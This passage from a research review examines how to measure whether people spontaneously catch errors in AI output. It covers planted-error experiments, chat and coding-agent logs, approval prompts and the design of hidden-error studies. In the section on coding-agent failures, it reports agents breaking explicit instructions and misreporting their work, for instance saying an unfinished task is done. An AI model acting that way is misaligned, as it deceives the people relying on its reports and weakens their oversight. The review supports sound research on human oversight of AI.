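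In most of the cases where programmers did not expose the defect, they had therefore checked something, but not the right thing. A researcher who counted any extra check as vigilance would report a rate of 92%, even though programmers exposed the defect in only about half of the cases. The same could happen in the transport department if the analyst carefully compared the spelling of place names but never added up the costs.

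The programmers had little sense of when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect unresolved (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect, although the longer figure includes time spent fixing it.

Resolution rates also varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 programmers (75%) fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 (8%) fixed a defect in a timetable program that merged two classes when one ended exactly as the next began. Without a group instructed to look for defects, we can't tell whether the timetable defect was too hard to find or the programmers just didn't look for it. Self-described beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers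 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

After the first three tasks, the programmers saw how their solutions had performed in fuller tests. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in that first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Their checks were more likely to succeed in the second round, although they did not check more often. Among those who produced evidence of the defect, 11 of 15 recognised it in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. These numbers are small, but they suggest that expecting errors can help people notice them as well as look for them.

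Practice may explain some of the improvement. But one programmer, who had thought all three tasks went well but had failed one, began to suspect "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. For people like him, the second round no longer measured unprompted checking. The first-round rate of 28% is the better estimate of resilience, and averaging both rounds would hide the change.

### Alertness after a visible failure

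Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure also made the programmers more alert on the next task, and that a single success was enough to undo this. The programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between.

The evidence for such a rapid decline is weak. The 11 cases came from six people, and different tasks appeared in different positions, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Fading alertness also does not fully explain the drop. Programmers resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so if their alertness had only worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. The correct task may have given them false reassurance, or the one success in 11 may have been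 partly bad luck. With so few cases, 50% is not clearly higher than 39% either, so the study does not establish that a visible failure makes people more alert than usual.

Researchers should still allow for this possibility when arranging hidden errors, because an obvious error just before a subtle one may raise the catch rate for the subtle one. Randomising the order and placing clean items between the errors makes this less likely to distort the average. Analysing only the first error each person meets avoids the problem altogether.

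Visible errors can also change how much people want to use a tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool visibly failed on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents whenever it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

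If the tool had kept the same success rates, each chance would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. Bids fell by six cents while this value fell by 20. The comparison is rough, because success also depended on how well participants described the diagram to the tool, but it suggests that people respond to errors they see, but less strongly than the tool's record would justify. Whether the failures involved simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference.

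The diagram experiment measured people's willingness to use a tool with known faults, and gave them no hidden errors to catch. It is relevant to studies of hidden errors because some participants will notice some of those errors and may change their opinion of the tool during the study. This becomes more likely as the researcher plants more errors.

### How spontaneous the checking was

None of these studies included a separate group told to find the errors in the AI's output. The share of wrong advice that people rejected measures their resilience better in some of the designs than in others.

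| Study | What the researchers told people | How often the AI was wrong | AI optional? | Outcome scored | Instructed group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | Alerts are occasionally wrong, so always double-check | For 3 of the 6 patients with alerts | No | Harmful drugs prescribed, safe drugs withheld | Partly: advice to look for errors when alerts were off |
| Dratsch and colleagues | The suggestions come from a new AI product | 12 of 40 cases, after 10 correct ones | No | Correct category | No |
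| Trial with 44 physicians | All had taken a course in AI literacy | 3 of 6 cases | Yes | Quality of diagnostic reasoning | No |
| Shaw and Nave | Use of the chatbot is up to you | About half of the questions | Yes | Correct answers, advice followed or rejected | No, but some people or questions had no AI |
| Møller and colleagues | Use the videos and the assistant as you like | 3–10% in rounds 1 and 2, about 90% in round 3 | Yes | Correct answers, parts of videos watched | No, but one group had no AI |
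| Dissanayake and colleagues | The automatic check covers only basic functions | Silent defects in 2 of 6 tasks, visible ones in 2 | No | Defects resolved, and each step towards that | No |
| Anthis and colleagues | The outcome of each attempt | 10%, 30% or 50% | Only after the demonstration | Bids to use the tool | No, since the errors were visible |

The general warnings in some of these studies are probably a minor problem, because most people who use AI at work have already read that it can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) found that such warnings had weak and mixed effects in the studies it reviewed. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Information about where an AI system tends to fail looked more promising. A general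 warning may therefore leave people behaving much as they would at work, while a specific one makes them behave more like the instructed group.

The tasks may matter more. The puzzles and video questions asked people for the answer the AI got wrong, so judging that answer was part of the task. People may catch even fewer errors in background figures they weren't asked about, like the total in the analyst's briefing.

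In most of these studies, the AI was also wrong far more often than the tools people ordinarily use. Catch rates might be lower in ordinary use, because rare errors, like rare weapons in luggage, are easier to miss. On the other hand, the researchers often chose convincing errors. Shaw and Nave planted the answers that people find most tempting, and Møller and colleagues instructed their assistant to be confident and specific while being wrong. Many ordinary errors are easier to catch, which could make catch rates higher in ordinary use.

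The outcome researchers score may not show how people reached it. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of people using AI to reach some goal. All 18 examined reliance, meaning whether the AI's output affected people's decisions, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. A correct final answer may come from someone who caught the AI's error, or from someone who never asked the AI and so never saw the error. If using the AI is optional, researchers need to report how many people saw the error as well as how many avoided it.

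The no-AI groups help to rule out the possibility that people missed the errors because they were unable to catch them. But these groups can't fully replace a group told to look for errors, because doing a task alone can be harder or easier than finding the errors in the AI's answers. A plausible wrong answer may mislead even someone who is looking for mistakes, or it may give her something easy to test, like the price of the ball in the bat-and-ball problem.

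Most of these experiments could have included an instructed group with little change. For example, Shaw and Nave could have shown some participants the chatbot's answers to all seven questions and asked them to find the wrong ones. That group's catch rate would have shown how many of the errors people accepted they could have found if asked to look.

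## Usage logs, surveys and interviews

The researchers who planted wrong answers knew what was wrong, but they also chose the tasks and how often the AI would fail. Other researchers have studied records of ordinary AI use or asked people how they check AI output. These studies cover real tasks, but it is much harder to tell which answers were wrong and who noticed.

### Failures without a complaint

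*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without their names. AI models judged that something had gone wrong in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of these failures, the user gave no sign of a problem. In 12%, the user reacted, for example by correcting the chatbot or repeating the request. In the other 9%, the user reacted to some problems but not to others.

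To label the conversations, three AI models first read each one separately and marked which of 63 signals it contained, such as a factual error or an expression of frustration. Then a model read only a short summary of those signals, without the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted.

To test the second stage, two models labelled the same 10,000 conversations. Each of the four possible labels counted as a separate yes-or-no decision, and the models agreed on 94% of these decisions when they worked from the summaries and 86% when they worked from the conversations themselves. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.84 with the summaries and 0.62 without them. The published breakdown implies that the models gave the same overall label to about 88% of conversations with the summaries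 and about 72% without them.

The models could agree and still be wrong, however, because both read the same summaries. One mistake in the first stage could lead both to the same wrong label. The models agreed less about the signals themselves, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors. Potts and Sudhof compared the models with each other, not with answers that people had checked, so the 63% and 79% are rough estimates.

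The 79% is also high because in 63% of the sampled conversations (coincidentally the same as the failure rate), the user sent only one message and so had no later chance to object. Nearly every failure in these conversations therefore counts as invisible. In longer conversations, half of the failures were invisible. The whole sample contained about 13,200 visible or mixed failures. If all of these occurred in longer conversations, those conversations also contained about 13,200 invisible failures, or about a quarter of the invisible total. Most invisible failures therefore came from conversations with only one user message.

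In the most common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call "the walkaway", the user stops writing although the chatbot hasn't met the request. Some of these users may have seen that the answer was wrong and looked elsewhere, which counts as a spontaneous challenge, so even the 50% can't be read as the share of errors that people missed.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message queries to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. The lower failure rate is evidence of progress, but the share of invisible failures is not evidence about users, because no user read the new answers.

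In a follow-up, *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), the same researchers used AI models to rate how skilfully people used ChatGPT in about 27,000 conversations from 2023 to 2025. After setting aside two large groups of unusual conversations, they found failures in 64% of conversations with the most fluent users and 24% of those with the least fluent. The fluent users brought harder tasks, which helps explain the difference. The most fluent users also reacted openly to 59% of the failures in their conversations, compared with 12% for the least fluent.

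Invisible failures were only somewhat less common among fluent users. Multiplying each group's failure rate by the share of its failures that were invisible gives invisible failures in about 14% of the most fluent users' conversations and 21% of the least fluent users'. The comparison is also partly circular, because the model that rated fluency treated passive acceptance of answers as a sign of low fluency, so users who never objected were more likely to get a low rating. The link between fluency and visible failures remained after the researchers adjusted for task complexity and conversation length, but this does not remove the circularity.

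### Checking work that looks finished

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, looked for signs that users were checking Claude's work, whether or not it contained errors. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) used a model to label 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced something like a document, an app or a piece of code. Users gave fuller instructions in these conversations than in the others. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

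The article's text gives the differences between rates but not the rates themselves, which are needed to judge how much the differences matter. A drop of 3.7 percentage points would be large if users otherwise checked facts in 10% of conversations, but small if they did so in half.

Anthropic suggests several reasons why people may not question work during a conversation. They may see no need to if the work looks finished. Factual accuracy may matter less in some tasks, such as designing a screen layout. People may also check the work outside the conversation, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

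The analyst's briefing is a polished document, so she might trust its total more than the same total in a chat reply. But if she added up the three costs on a calculator, the chat log would not show it. A researcher could give some analysts the wrong total in a chat reply and others the same wrong total in a formatted briefing, then compare the recommendations they write.

### Approving an agent's actions

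Coding agents often leave a clearer record, because many ask the developer to approve or reject an action, such as deleting a file, before they take it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval.

We can't tell whether a 97% approval rate reflects careless checking unless we know how many requests were harmful. If 3% were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would someone who rejected 3% at random. Rejections are ambiguous too, since a developer can reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach.

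Anthropic also ran a test in which it knew the right answer. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

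The 13.6% figure measures resilience to one type of error, and it may underestimate how careful developers are with their own projects, where losing a file would matter to them. Fatigue could explain the decline, but the testers who saw the command late may also have differed from those who saw it early. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing these prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. No testers were asked to look for dangerous commands, but most would presumably have recognised a clearly dangerous one if they had been.

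Approval rates also leave out people who have switched the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They seem to have partly replaced approving each step with interrupting when necessary. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, but others happened because the agent was slow or the user wanted to take over, so not every interruption is a challenge.

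Developers object more often to an agent's work than to its requests for permission. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 coding sessions that developers had agreed to share publicly. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns. The researchers also compared what the agents wrote with the code that developers finally saved to their projects. Only 59.4% of the agents' code survived, mainly because developers left much of it out. This comparison captures rejections that developers never mentioned in the conversation, but it cannot show whether the discarded code was wrong or merely unwanted.

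### What people say they do

Surveys can cover checks that leave no record. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. In it, 63% said they compare the agents' code with the requirements when reviewing it, and 51% said they find it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Asking developers whether they check code doesn't establish whether they notice the errors in it, because a developer can check every time and still miss a convincing one.

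People who check one thing carefully may not check another. In the same survey, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. A researcher who asked the analyst how carefully she checks her sources might therefore learn little about whether she adds up the costs.

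*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 people about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Most (76.6%) said they take more care when an agent asks to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges. These answers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's test, in which 86% of testers approved a dangerous command. However, the two groups were different people doing different work, so the comparison does not prove that the survey respondents exaggerated.

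In a Microsoft survey, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues asked knowledge workers about their own thinking. According to Wu and colleagues, workers with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking when using it. This does not show that confident workers missed more errors, because some may have had good reason to check less. People also cannot report errors they never noticed, and in the laboratory, programmers who left defects in their code were mostly confident that it was right.

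Fixed-choice questions can miss even things that people are willing to discuss. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) followed 43 software students through a semester-long project. In open answers and group discussions, some students described handing their judgment over to AI, which the fixed-choice questions did not detect.

### Watching researchers check

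Observation can reveal what surveys miss. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers think aloud while using AI tools for 30 minutes on tasks from their own work. Participants knew the study was about how they look for information, but learned only afterwards that it focused on verification.

Participants often began to check when an answer conflicted with something they already knew, much as truth-default theory would predict. They could also stop checking after one item proved accurate. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations in the past, found a quotation in the original paper and then did not check the next two.

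Six participants noticed inaccuracies but did nothing about them. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of an AI model, but said it "kind of doesn't matter". That may have been sensible, but a researcher with only the log could not tell whether the participant had ignored the error or missed it. Six participants also put off checking until they needed the information for their own work. A researcher who stopped recording at the end of the chat would count every postponed check as a miss, including any that were done later. Some may never have been done.

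In the think-aloud study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, participants didn't voice most of their quick decisions not to check, so the researchers could not observe them. Having to explain their work to an observer may also have made participants more careful than usual.

### From records to a study

A researcher who wants realistic tasks for the transport department can start with logs of the requests that analysts have already made to their AI system. Logs can also suggest which kinds of errors to plant. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected problems from 20,574 coding sessions, including some from an earlier release of the SWE-chat collection. The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38% of the problems and misreported its own work in 23%, for example by saying that a task was finished when it wasn't.

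Tang and colleagues counted only problems that developers objected to in the conversation, so their count leaves out errors that everyone missed. Those errors matter most to someone studying resilience. To find them, the researcher has to check a sample of the AI's output herself, for instance by recalculating every total in 200 old briefings. This would also give her a realistic error rate for that kind of mistake.

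An AI model could help her search, but she would need to verify its findings. In the study by Tang and colleagues, a model first extracted 29,896 problems, and a second pass kept only 53.9% of them. In some of the discarded cases, the model had flagged the agent's actions even though the developer had not complained. Using the first count would have nearly doubled the apparent number of problems. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining cases and judged 93% to be genuine.

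The logs and observations also show how many forms a response to an error can take. Most would leave no clear trace in the analyst's chat log:

| What the analyst does about the wrong total | In the chat log? | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the AI system that the total is wrong | Yes | |
| Writes the correct total in her recommendation | No | The finished recommendation |
| Looks up the figures in the accounts | No | A screen recording or access records |
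| Stops using the briefing | Only as silence | A screen recording or an interview |
| Plans to check before sending | No | The version she sends |
| Notices the error and lets it stand | No | An interview afterwards |

The last row is not a challenge, but the researcher needs to distinguish it from a failure to notice. Interviewing analysts before the study can help the researcher avoid planting errors they would consider too trivial to correct. Interviewing an analyst afterwards can reveal whether she saw the wrong total, although her answer may be as unreliable as those of Hofling's nurses.

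## Choosing and calibrating the hidden errors

The researcher in the transport department has recalculated the totals and looked up the sources in 200 old briefings, so she has a stock of real mistakes made by the AI system. She can't use them all, because some are trivial, some are nearly impossible to find, and a few are so glaring that they would give the study away. The mistakes she chooses will largely determine her results. In the programming study with silent defects, the share of programmers who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the task.

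### Real mistakes or altered text

The most realistic errors are those an AI system makes during the study. Blanchard and colleagues list a trial of this kind by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public consulted live language models about ten medical scenarios and saw whatever errors the models made. But two people can then get different wrong answers to the same question. If only one objects, she may have been more careful, or her error may have been easier to notice.

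Altering a correct output gives the researcher more control. She can produce two briefings that differ in a single number and use the correct one as the clean item. But she may invent a mistake the system would never make.

A good compromise is to copy the system's own mistakes. If old briefings contain wrong totals under correct lists of costs, she can put the same kind of wrong total into a new briefing and leave the rest of the system's wording alone. Or she can keep a faulty passage unchanged and write a corrected version to pair with it. Both methods are biased towards mistakes that her own checks can find, so she should also ask experienced analysts which errors have caused trouble in the past.

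She needs recent output from the system her participants use. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) covers errors in answers about scientific papers, which it sorts into 20 patterns in seven categories. The answers came from Mixtral, a small open model from 2023, so the categories are still a useful checklist, but their frequencies are a poor guide to what a current system gets wrong.

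### Type, consequence and what it takes to see the error

Four broad types of error are enough for a four-page briefing: wrong facts, false citations, faulty reasoning and omissions. For each error, the researcher should also record what a reader needs to notice it and what would happen if nobody did.

| Error in the briefing | Type | What a reader needs | If it gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three costs add up to 9.9 million, but the total says 8.9 million | Wrong fact | Reading and a quick sum | The council budgets a million too little |
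| The route crosses a bridge that is closed to heavy vehicles | Wrong fact | Background knowledge of the city | The buses can't run as planned |
| The passenger survey it cites does not exist | False citation | An outside source | The council relies on invented demand |
| It credits a new route for a rise in passengers that began before the route opened | Faulty reasoning | Close reading of the dates | The council expects too many passengers |
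| It does not mention that the depot's lease ends next year | Omission | Background knowledge or the lease | The department faces an unplanned cost |

The first two errors are of the same type, but an analyst who has just moved to the city could find only the first. If a researcher compared "wrong facts" with "false citations" without recording what someone must do to find each error, she might be measuring the difference between checking a sum and searching the web.

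*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) argues that students can easily verify false references and facts by looking them up, while flawed reasoning goes unnoticed because detecting it takes expertise. But people often don't look up references and facts. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked ten scientists to point out shortcomings in a model's answers about their own papers, and then to review the answers again with a checklist. Only one scientist mentioned fabricated citation details the first time, and that seems to have been luck, since the error was in the scientist's own name. Eight mentioned them with the checklist, though the extra time in the second pass may explain some of the increase. All ten noticed without the checklist that the model had misinterpreted their papers.

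An error's type alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to catch. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), 27 participants judged 120 items each and got 84% right. They did best on errors about how things are related and worst on errors about a thing's attributes, but the differences were small. Researchers therefore have to measure how hard each error is to catch.

Omissions are awkward to test because participants have no wrong sentence to point to. The clean twin is the same briefing with the missing sentence restored, and any question about the missing content counts as a challenge. One scientist in Martin-Boyle's study worried that readers who didn't know a paper couldn't tell that an answer had ignored a whole section of it. An omission is a fair test only if participants know, or can look up, what should have been there.

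The hidden errors should be consequential, because people can reasonably let a trivial error stand. A manager can rate each candidate error by whether she would want it fixed before the recommendation went out. The participant's task should also depend on the erroneous detail, since an analyst who never needs the depot costs has little reason to read them.

None of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared different kinds of content within one design, so there is little direct evidence about which kinds people check without being asked. To find out, a researcher could choose a false citation and a faulty inference that people find equally often when told to look for errors. If analysts who are not told to look challenge one far more often than the other, a difference in their ability to find the two errors is unlikely to be the reason.

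### The calibration procedure

Before the main study, the researcher tests her candidates in five steps.

1. She collects about three times as many candidate errors as she needs and writes a correct twin for each.
2. Two experts, working separately and with access to the accounts and sources, read both versions without knowing which one she altered. She keeps an error only if both experts pick the altered version as wrong and agree on the correction.
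3. She gives the briefing to a separate instructed group, made up of the same kind of people as the main study but none of its participants. They have their usual tools and plenty of time, and she tells them to find all the errors without giving the number or kind.
4. For each error, she counts how many people find it. For each correct twin, she counts how many object.
5. She drops errors that almost nobody or almost everybody finds, rewrites any correct passage that draws many objections, and fixes the list.

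The experts in the second step should know the subject. In a study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, subject specialists and an AI developer labelled the same kinds of answers. They produced 49 different labels but had only 20 in common. In one answer, a specialist noticed that the model had muddled the history of a series of tests, but the developer did not.

Suppose 40 instructed analysts look for five candidate errors, with these invented results:

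| Candidate error | Found by | Share | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle costs spread over the wrong number of years | 2 of 40 | 5% | Drop |
| Rise in passengers credited to a route that opened later | 16 of 40 | 40% | Keep |
| Invented passenger survey | 24 of 40 | 60% | Keep |
| Percentage that contradicts the table above it | 30 of 40 | 75% | Keep |
| Wrong city in the main heading | 39 of 40 | 98% | Drop |

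The error in the vehicle costs is so hard to find that its checking gap can only be small. If 5% of people find it when they try and nobody catches it unasked, the gap is five points, which a study of ordinary size could not distinguish from zero. The error may still be the most dangerous of the five, so the researchers should tell the department that human review won't stop it, and the department should have software or a specialist check those figures.

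The wrong city is a problem because most uninstructed analysts would probably notice it too, and it could put them on guard for the rest of the briefing. But a wrong total can be just as easy to find when people are asked to check, and most can still miss it when they aren't. Before dropping an error that nearly everyone finds when asked, the researcher can show it to a dozen uninstructed people. If few of them react, she should keep it.

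The three errors she keeps are hard enough that some people miss them, but not so hard that nobody finds them. Their average capacity is 58%, but she chose errors with middling capacity, so this average does not estimate how many of the system's errors people can find in general. The rate for each error is also imprecise, so if 16 of 40 people find an error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%. That is precise enough for sorting errors, but she needs a new instructed group in the main study to calculate the checking gap.

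### Why rare errors are easier to miss

After calibrating the errors, researchers must still decide how many to plant, because people miss targets more often when they are rare, as in luggage screening. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial search task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the same effect with road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

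The best evidence from ordinary work comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part in a study but did not know which cases were planted, and each saw about eight of them. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers, compared with the 30% the group had missed in the clinic. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

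The radiologists in the laboratory also knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues explain that they could not separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of rarity. Radiologists in the clinic would have noticed at once if the rate had risen to even 10%, and a laboratory session at 1% would have required thousands of normal mammograms.

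People may also be more likely to miss a particular kind of target if it rarely appears. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in 27% of cases, and items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92%. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

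Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets more often. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting a target rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not change detectably. This estimate is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts. A higher threshold should also reduce false alarms, but *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found more misses for rare targets with no change in false alarms.

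Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that people often see a rare target but have already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. They asked 20 people to search for tools among other objects. As the share of displays with a tool fell from 50% to 10% and then 2%, misses rose from 10% to 19% and then 31%. In the group that could correct their previous answer, misses were only 4%, 10% and 10%. They concluded that allowing corrections eliminates the effect, but with ten people in each group they could easily have overlooked a real rise from 4% to 10%. They also doubted that hasty key presses could explain misses in radiology, where readers take much longer over each image, so the later mammogram results probably need another explanation. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group had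 little success with slowing people down.

A newer explanation is that people miss rare targets because they get bored and their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls and asked them after one in four displays whether their minds had been on the task. Minds wandered more when targets were rare, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the extra misses. Dewis and colleagues still think that rarity has some direct effect, because models without a direct effect fitted only slightly better than models with one.

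Feedback matters more than this dispute for a study of hidden errors. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity raised the threshold more when people learned after every display whether they had been right. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which people sorted images of blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous. People missed fewer cancerous cells when the share of cancerous cells in the separate images used for feedback was 50% instead of 20%. They seem to have learned from the feedback how often to expect cancer. This may be why Groh's participants, who got no feedback, hardly responded to the share of fakes. A researcher who wants participants to keep their ordinary expectations should therefore give no feedback before the study ends.

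Everyone in these experiments was told to search, so the results show how rarity affects people's capacity to find targets. Nobody has shown how much rarity affects an analyst who isn't looking for errors.

### The base-rate dilemma

Suppose one in fifty of a department's ordinary briefings contains a serious error. If a researcher keeps to this rate and gives 200 analysts ten short briefings each, they will read 2,000 briefings but see only about 40 errors. Four out of five analysts will never see one. If the rest catch 30% of the errors, she will have 12 catches, and her estimate of the catch rate will have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. To get 400 encounters with an error, she would need 2,000 analysts.

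She could instead put an error in every second briefing, which would give the same 200 analysts 1,000 errors, five each. If an analyst has a 30% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one of the five is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Catching an error is a kind of feedback, and the analyst may then start checking because of the study, like the programmer who suspected a trap in the questions. Several of the AI experiments used error rates this high.

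One solution is to use a single long document with one error. A four-page briefing might contain 50 statements that a reader could check, one of them wrong. The error rate is still one in 50 statements, but every analyst now encounters an error, so 200 analysts give 200 encounters instead of 40. Because each analyst sees only one planted error, they can't learn from an earlier one.

This design yields only a single yes or no from each analyst, so the study needs many people and can't rank them. If the department has only 14 analysts, the researcher can instead copy the mammogram study and slip a few errors into the normal flow of work over several months. None of the radiologists in that study reported recognising a planted case as out of place.

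### Placing and rotating the errors

An analyst reading the opening lines is still fresh and perhaps curious about the study. The researcher should therefore leave the first two pages of the briefing correct and put the errors in the last two, when the analyst has settled into her usual way of working. However, the analyst may be tired by the last pages or never reach them. A screen recording can show whether she opened them.

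Position can then distort comparisons between errors. If the invented survey always comes last, a low catch rate may reflect fatigue. To prevent this, the researcher makes three versions of the briefing, each with one of the errors she kept:

| Version | Passenger trend | Passenger survey | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| B | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| C | Correct | Correct | Wrong |

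She prints the three passages in three orders, so that each comes first, second and third equally often. This makes nine briefings. With 180 uninstructed analysts assigned at random, 20 read each briefing. Each error has 60 readers, 20 in each position, and its correct version has 120. The clean items therefore match the errors exactly and require no extra reading. The instructed group needs the same nine briefings in the same proportions.

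Rotation works only if the passages make sense in any order. If one refers back to another, the researcher has to either rewrite them or keep the order fixed, in which case she can't separate the effect of the error from the effect of its position.

If the researcher has to give each analyst several briefings, she can put the error in a late one and leave the rest correct. She should also hold back any results that would reveal the tool's mistakes, as Anthis and colleagues did in their diagram experiment. Participants didn't see what the AI had made from their own prompts until the end.

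### Errors that nobody planted

The "correct" parts of a briefing may contain mistakes too, as real manuscripts do, so some apparent false challenges will be justified. Suppose 5% of the clean items contain an accidental error, and analysts challenge 30% of these and 2% of the items that really are correct. The apparent false-challenge rate is then

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%,

instead of 2%, and 44% of the supposed false challenges are right. Accidental errors can also put an analyst on guard before she reaches the planted one.

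Planting one error can create others. If the researcher changes the total from 9.9 to 8.9 million, a later sentence saying that depots account for 26% of the total also becomes wrong, because the depots' 2.6 million is 29% of 8.9 million. This gives the reader a second clue. The researcher can change the percentage or delete the sentence, but she needs to search the whole briefing for anything that depends on the altered number.

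Two people should audit the material separately, recalculating every figure, opening every source and comparing every factual statement with a record. They should use a checklist, because the scientists reported much more with one. Suppose the first auditor finds 12 accidental errors and the second finds 10, with eight on both lists. The second has found two thirds of the first one's errors. If her 10 are also two thirds of all the accidental errors, there are about 15. Together the auditors have found 14, which leaves about one. This estimate is usually too low, because errors that are hard for one person to find tend to be hard for the other.

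The researcher should investigate anything that even one auditor flags, because a majority vote can miss more errors than a single auditor would when errors are rare. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, people missed 51% of the cancerous cells when only 10% of the images showed one, and majority votes among seven people missed more.

The calibration group doubles as another audit, since 40 people told to find every error will flag passages that the researcher thought were correct. She should check each of these and fix the real mistakes before the main study, though some will still get through. When an analyst in the main study challenges a clean item, someone who doesn't know the analyst's group should check the facts before anyone counts the challenge as false.

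## Concealing the purpose, consent and debriefing

Even a well-chosen error is of little use if the analysts know why it is there, because the researcher is then measuring something close to capacity. Hiding the purpose is difficult because participants try to work out what a study is about. Hiding it also gives the researcher duties to participants, who agreed to take part without knowing everything.

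In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) argued that participants look for the researcher's hypothesis and tend to behave in ways that support it, often without realising. Orne called the cues that point to the hypothesis *demand characteristics*. They include rumours, the recruitment notice, the researcher's manner, the room and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a training session can guess that the researcher expects a change.

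Participants also work hard for researchers. Orne's team gave people a stack of about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet, and took away their watches. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, while participants were still working. In another version, people had to tear up each finished sheet before starting the next, and they went on for several hours. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group. But someone who will add random digits for hours because a researcher asked her to may also add up a column of bus costs that she would have copied without checking at work.

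### How much being studied changes behaviour

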